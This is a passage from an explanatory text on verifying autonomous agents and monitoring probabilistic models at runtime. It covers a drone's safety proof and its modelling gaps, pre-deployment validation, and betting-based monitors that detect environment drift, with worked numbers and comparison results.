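Archibald and colleagues changed the patrol goal so that it succeeds only in good weather, and added a similar goal for the return flight. The safety property then held. The first design has 167 states and 242 transitions and took 54 seconds to build. The corrected one has 282 states and 373 transitions and took 129 seconds. Both took about a third to half a second per state, which is close to AJPF's speed on the smallest satellite proof.

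Neither design always completes its mission. An object may never appear, or the weather may turn harsh whenever the drone is about to fly. As with the careful rubble lifter, proving completion would require another assumption.

Each proof by Archibald and colleagues covers only what the automaton allows, although they say their method covers "all possible environments". In the drone's automaton, a detected object never disappears, and harsh weather always ends after the drone has waited, never before. The drone also perceives everything correctly. The weather cannot change between the agent's last observation and its next action, and flying home is a single action, so the model excludes storms that begin during the flight home.

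An automaton like this could also serve as a monitor. After each cycle, a program would check whether δ permits the newly observed state, allowing for the effects of the agent's own action. It would detect weather that clears early, but not a faulty weather sensor whose readings follow the expected pattern.

### Monitoring probabilities

The monitors described so far only separate permitted events from forbidden ones. If a camera that should misread 5% of images starts to misread 30%, each mistake is still permitted, so these monitors don't detect the change. Researchers are developing probabilistic trace expressions, most recently in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026). Others test probabilistic models against new data.

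Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, check before deployment whether a new environment fits the model. They learn a range for each probability from data, as in the intervals for the braking car, and calculate the highest probability of a violation, β, that these ranges allow. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability 1 − γ that its true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. With confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. If the new environment differs too much from the old one, the confidence falls, but the calculation for the old model remains valid.

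During operation, a monitor has to test the model after every step, and repeated testing can cause false alarms. Even a fair coin will eventually produce a suspicious run of heads. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a test based on betting against the model.

In their example, a robot moves left or right along a line of cells. According to the model, each move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the robot slips the other way. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Whenever the robot tries to move right, the monitor multiplies its wealth by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. If the model is correct, the average factor is at most

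0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995,

so the monitor cannot expect to gain. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that its wealth ever reaches 20 to 1/20, however long the run. If the monitor raises its alarm at 20, a correct model therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering it.

Now suppose that an unmodelled wind raises the success rate for moves to the right to 0.95. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

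0.95 ln 1.1 + 0.05 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045

per move, and the monitor reaches 20 after about ln 20 / 0.045 ≈ 67 moves.

A real monitor does not know about the wind, so it has to learn which bets pay. Kurečka and colleagues start 300 random betting rules at once and average their wealth. The rules that suit the actual environment grow exponentially and soon dominate the average. How quickly this happens depends on the information that the rules use. With 13 cells and a robot that tries to move left 90% of the time, the average detection times were:

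| What the monitor uses | Steps until alarm |
|---|---|
| A separate estimate for each cell and direction | about 2,100 |
| Only how probable the model considered each outcome | about 1,200 |
| The model's probabilities and the robot's coordinates | about 350 |
| The true wind, known in advance | about 130 |

The second row adapts a method from Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, which scores each of the model's predictions and tracks the average score. It takes only about 260 microseconds per step, even with a million possible outcomes, but it can miss a systematic error. The wind makes 5% of moves to the right and 45% of moves to the left fail. If the robot moves left and right equally often, 25% of its moves fail overall, which is exactly the middle of the model's range, so this monitor never detects the wind.

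Kurečka and colleagues compared the methods on 925 combinations of environment, error and model. They counted the runs in which a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. Their own monitor missed 5.0% of these runs, the score-based one missed 15.8%, and the one with separate estimates missed 21.5%. When the model was correct, the false-alarm rate always stayed below the 5% limit.

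These monitors detect gradual errors that a trace expression cannot, but they need many observations. A robot that can crash within the first hundred steps may crash before any alarm. In the experiments, the model was wrong from the start. If a sensor instead begins to fail after months of normal operation, many of the betting rules will have lost most of their wealth by then, which could delay the alarm.
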